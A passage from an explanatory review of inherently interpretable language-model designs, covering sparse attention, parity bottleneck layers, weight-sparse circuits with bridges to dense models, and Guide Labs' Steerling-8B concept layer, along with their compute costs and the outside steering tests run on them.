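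A better test used new prompts written from the labels alone. For an expert that completes common phrases, a prompt might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should make "room" more likely. Across 30 experts, the expert being tested was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it unused about 80% of the time. The test estimates each expert's direct contribution without switching the expert off. Herbst and colleagues call the labels tentative summaries and recommend ablations as a further check.

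They also tested how well a single neuron inside an expert could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because each concept could be matched to the best of many experts and was tested only on tokens the router had sent to that expert. Still, it suggests that the inside of an expert may be easier to study than an ordinary MLP. It is unclear whether EMO's experts share this advantage, because the evidence that they specialise by subject comes from where the router sends tokens.

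### Attention with fewer links

Modules of this kind leave attention unchanged. An attention head can link every token to all the tokens before it, so even a simple behaviour may involve many routes. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) removed most of these links from models after their main training.

They added a gate to every link. A gate is more likely to open when the later token's query matches the earlier token's key, and a closed gate blocks the link completely. (Ordinary attention gives a poor match a small weight, but never exactly zero.) Further training then minimises

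expected number of open gates, while keeping prediction loss ≤ τ

where τ is a limit that the researchers set in advance. This avoids having to guess the strength of a penalty. While the loss is below the limit, the procedure pushes harder to close gates, and when the loss rises above it, the pressure eases.

The loss limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which started at 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, so their performance fell slightly. On average, only 0.22% of the links stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. In GPT-2, that is far less than one link per token in each head. Training on a single graphics processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo. In a preliminary test, a sparse version of another model retrieved facts from texts of about 8,000 tokens as well as a dense version did.

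The circuits that remained were much smaller. The team ranked the parts of each model by how much they affected its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, then counted how many it took to explain 90% of that preference. For copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and about 5 to 97 times fewer links.

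In one example, GPT-2 had to complete "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect that features for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Finding the heads responsible for a connection between features also took minutes per prompt instead of hours.

Drori's warning about pruned circuits also applies to the circuits Draye and colleagues found. They fixed the parts outside each circuit either at zero or at their average values, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. But they ranked parts by their individual effects instead of searching for the smallest combination that works, which makes them less likely to have found a circuit the model doesn't use.

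The larger limitation is that these circuits explain the sparse model rather than the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important attention heads in GPT-2 before and after the extra training and found that only about 40–50% were the same. They expected this, because they wanted training to reorganise the computation into something simpler. A company that wanted to explain its model's answers this way would have to deploy the sparse version.

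### Wide layers with few active features

A designer can make activations sparse by widening a layer and keeping only its most active neurons on. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, a five-layer model trained on children's stories, keeps only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. Automatic explanations of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss (guessing would score 0.5).

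Wide layers require more computing resources as models grow. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build them with fewer resources. Its ParityTransformer places a bottleneck before every MLP. Much like a sparse autoencoder, the bottleneck represents the residual stream using a few features chosen from a very large set. It passes only that representation to the MLP. Because the bottleneck is part of the model, unlike an autoencoder trained afterwards, the MLP cannot use any information the features leave out.

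The usual way to do this is to learn a direction for every feature and store all the directions in a dictionary at each layer. That would expand one of the team's 205-million-parameter models to 3.4 billion parameters. The ParityTransformer instead calculates each direction from the feature's number as needed.

For each coordinate of a feature's direction, a fixed rule selects some digits of the feature's number in binary. The coordinate is positive if an even number of the selected digits are ones, and negative otherwise. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. A coordinate of its direction is positive if the rule selects the first two digits, which are both ones, and negative if it selects the first and last, since only the first is a one. Every coordinate has size 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates.

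The directions must be nearly perpendicular, or the features will interfere with one another. Mack and colleagues chose rules from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantee that the overlap between any two directions is at most

2/√*d* + 1/*d*

An overlap of 0 means two directions are perpendicular, and an overlap of 1 means they are identical. With 1,024 coordinates, the limit on overlap is about 0.06, and the method can supply about a million directions.

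Checking a million features for every token would still be slow, so the model searches in stages. It scores a first group of features, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those. In early versions, as many as 90% of the features stopped being used during training. Adjusting each feature's score for its average and spread solved the problem.

The design assumes that the particular directions don't matter much. If they are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at once, training should fit understandable concepts to them. The team trained models on 20 billion tokens to test this, then measured how much less training a dense model needed to reach about the same loss:

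| Model size | Times as many tokens | Times as long per token | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 9.4 | 1.47 | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 | 1.22 | about 8 times |

Training takes longer mostly because it needs more text, as the calculation itself is only moderately slower. The lower figure for the larger model is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

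The ParityTransformer's features gave better control over the model than those of sparse autoencoders trained on dense models. In three tasks, including choosing a gendered pronoun and a later year, Mack and colleagues could change the model's answer by editing fewer features. The ParityTransformer also almost entirely avoided feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead.

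However, automatic explanations of the model's features were less accurate than those of autoencoder features. This accuracy score may be unreliable, because partly random autoencoders did well on a similar one. Still, the result suggests that a feature the model certainly uses may still be hard to describe in words.

The guarantee about what the features leave out also covers only the MLPs. When the team tried bottlenecks before the attention layers, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret, so attention still works on the ordinary residual stream. The third task, working out which of two people receives something, depends mainly on attention, and it showed the smallest advantage over autoencoders.

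## What readable models cost and whether they can match ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models take far more compute to train than the ParityTransformer. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Nobody yet knows how to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team therefore considers them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models, reports a much smaller penalty for its own design, Steerling-8B, though that design makes less of the model interpretable.

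### Why sparse weights are expensive

The chips that train language models cannot easily skip multiplications by zero, so a network in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero can take as long to run as a network of the same size with no zeros. Most of the chips' speed comes from units called tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. If the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly every block is mostly zeros but takes as long to process as a block without any.

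The alternative is to pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the chip's general-purpose units. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 60 trillion operations a second and the tensor cores about 989 trillion, so each nonzero weight takes about 16 times as long to process as a weight in a dense model does on the tensor cores. If 1,000 of a matrix's million weights are nonzero, they take as long as 16,000 would on the tensor cores. In theory, that is still about 60 times faster than processing the whole matrix.

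Fetching scattered numbers from memory also slows the computation. Based on calculation speed alone, skipping zeros should save time when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it did so only below 1%. Tensor cores can also exploit zeros when every group of four weights contains at least two, but this at most doubles their speed.

Training also uses compute and memory on weights that have been set to zero. Because these weights can become nonzero again, the procedure calculates a gradient (how the loss would change) for every weight. The optimiser also stores two running averages for each one. When the team kept only the most important averages, training worked less well.

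The team trained without the special code for skipping zeros, because rebuilding everything around it would have slowed the research. Better engineering could therefore recover some of the lost efficiency, as could fixing the many neurons that stop working during training. But Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

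### Growth helps, but more data may not

When the team widened its networks and kept the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller, which makes them easier to read. A wider network gives training more places to put those weights and leaves fewer per neuron. Raising L0 at a fixed width also lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

Widening a network improves both capability and readability, but it wastes a lot of compute on hardware that processes the zero weights. Doubling the width makes a typical weight matrix four times as large, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. This is a drawback because developers usually make models more capable by increasing both size and data.

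### Readable stand-ins for larger models

Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They would study such models to learn what to look for in more complicated ones, much as biologists study fruit flies. This would work best if sparse and dense models developed similar circuits. So far, the team has found that both kinds of model do badly at predicting largely the same tokens. This is weak evidence of similar circuits, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

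A more direct approach is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. The team trains the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP block, and penalises errors in the translation. The team also runs the first layers of one model, translates the activations, finishes the run in the other model, and penalises any difference from the dense model's normal output.

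The researchers tried this with two four-layer models. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of mark. They calculated how the channel's value would change if the mark were single, used the bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" as "while True", had a weaker effect.

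The dense model therefore uses information that the bridge can locate, at least in these two hand-picked cases. It might still process that information in different steps than the sparse model does.

Explaining everything a frontier model does this way would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked in a comment how the method would scale to the "high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". Those presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels of the string circuit. Even under optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and people may need AI to make sense of them. They also say that some behaviour may have no simple description.

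### Steerling-8B's concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs much less compute. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens one block at a time. It uses a version of the concept bottleneck. In the original form, a model that identifies birds might first predict labelled concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those alone.

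A language model needs many more concepts. To create them, Guide Labs had an AI model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained another model to label the training data. In a small study covering 34 concepts, people saw words associated with each concept and rated how well different names fitted. The AI-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written.

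In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's result *h*, a list of numbers, goes straight to an output layer that gives every possible next token a score. Steerling first divides *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part multiplies a learned direction for each labelled concept by how active that concept is, then adds up the results. The unknown part does the same for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

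Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a high" and the model is scoring "fever" as the next token. A medical concept has an activation of 0.9, and its direction adds 4 to the score at full activation, so it contributes 3.6. A concept for formal tone contributes 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2, which brings the known part to 3.4. If the unknown part is 1.0 and the residual is 0.6, the total score is 5.0. Removing only the medical concept would lower it to 1.4.

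The parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever remains. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could account for most of a score, so they randomly drop it during training to discourage this. They measure the concepts' share of a score by the absolute sizes of the parts. In the example, the share is (3.4 + 1.0) / (3.4 + 1.0 + 0.6), or 88%. Steerling's average before instruction tuning was 87.6%.

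The 87.6% includes the unlabelled concepts, whose meaning someone would still have to work out. The measure can also overstate the concepts' importance when their contributions cancel. If the labelled concepts contributed 3, the unlabelled ones −3 and the residual 0.5, the concepts' share would be 92%, although the final score would be 0.5, the same as the residual alone.

An earlier version of the design had no residual. Guide Labs added one, and when Madsen and colleagues tried removing it, which made the bottleneck stricter, the model lost enough capability that they kept the residual.

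### How small is the offset?

In December 2025, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo wrote in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the concept layer imposes a "fixed tax" that stays small as models grow. Ismail and Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but the company has since published detailed measurements.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer across three orders of magnitude of compute. They used both diffusion models and autoregressive models, the usual kind that predict one token after another. For each compute budget *C*, they estimated the lowest loss that any model size could reach, then fitted the formula

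lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Model family | α without concept layer | α with concept layer | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

Madsen and colleagues describe these differences as a small, fixed offset. They warn that the exponents are probably misleading in suggesting that models with the layer catch up as compute grows. Every model uses the same concept library, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a particular disadvantage, which makes progress at larger sizes look faster.

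Steerling's actual loss of 2.72 supports that warning. Extending the formula from the small models gives a predicted loss of about 2.25, while a curve that allows progress to level off gives 2.61.

These results are evidence that the penalty for interpretability does not grow rapidly with model size, but the penalty at 8 billion parameters remains uncertain. With an exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is only 5% too high needs about 2.3 times the compute to close the gap.

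The benchmark results are mixed. Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute:

| Model | Average before instruction tuning (%) | Average after instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
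| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Steerling's average is about 11% below the mean of the other models, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. After instruction tuning, the gap is about 26%.

The concept layer may explain little of either gap. The other models were trained with more compute and on different data, and Steerling's training had problems, including too little maths and code. The fairest comparison would be with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without the layer. The models in the table also date from 2023 to early 2025, so even if Steerling matched them, it would still be far behind the best current models.

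Guide Labs also reports that readability improves with scale. In its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models detected concepts more accurately and separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly. More training data brought the concepts' directions closer to the meanings of their labels. OpenAI found that more data enlarged circuits, but the two results are compatible because the groups measured different things. Guide Labs trained its models directly to improve three of its four measures, so some improvement with scale is unsurprising. The fourth, which it didn't train for directly, is how well a concept's label matches the tokens the concept promotes. An AI judge rated this match 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling.

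### What the two costs pay for

Steerling's concept layer comes after the transformer, so it describes the transformer's result without explaining how the transformer produced it. OpenAI's string circuit shows how a model chooses the right closing quotation mark. Steerling might show that a concept for Python strings made a closing mark more likely, but it wouldn't show the steps that identified the right mark. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

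The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute for weight sparsity and the 4% of parameters in Steerling's concept layer therefore provide different kinds of interpretability. A developer who wants to know whether an answer draws on legal or medical ideas may need only the concept layer. Checking for hidden goals would probably also require looking inside the transformer, and only about 8 of Steerling's labels concern alignment. If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are already readable, neither method may be worthwhile.

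### Does changing a concept change the answer?

If the concepts have the effects their labels suggest, people should be able to steer the model by changing them. At first, steering worked poorly in Steerling. Late in pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts in one test never activated, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes. On scales from 0 to 2, the score for the chosen concept's presence in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality on the earlier version, so steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text.

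An outside test in March 2026 was less favourable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling to identify hazards, such as dangerous drug interactions, in 400 clinical cases. They then looked for the concepts that best separated the hazards it caught from those it missed, and changed the activations of 20 concepts for each case.

The main results come from the 200 cases written by a physician, in which Steerling originally missed 85 hazards and caught 47. The best setting for the hazard concepts, which oddly was to switch them off, fixed 17 of the misses but caused the model to miss 25 of the hazards it had caught. Switching off random concepts instead fixed 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, but the difference from switching off the hazard concepts was not statistically significant.

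Guide Labs built a general library of 33,732 concepts. Only about 8% of them fall under medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe them all as medical. That is still roughly 2,700 concepts, so a lack of relevant labels is unlikely to explain the result by itself.

A bigger problem is that Steerling could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Its answers may also have varied by chance, since the researchers used random sampling for the original run. If the model had answered the physician-written cases again, with the same 36% chance of flagging each hazard, it would have corrected about 30 misses and missed about 30 hazards it had flagged before. The result for random concepts is similar. A second run without steering would show how many of the changes came from chance.

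The researchers had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model that was somewhat better at the task. They calculated the average difference between its activations on hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then shifted its activations strongly in that direction. This post hoc method corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Because both the models and the methods differed, the comparison cannot show that post hoc steering is better in general, but Steerling's built-in concepts gave it no visible advantage here.
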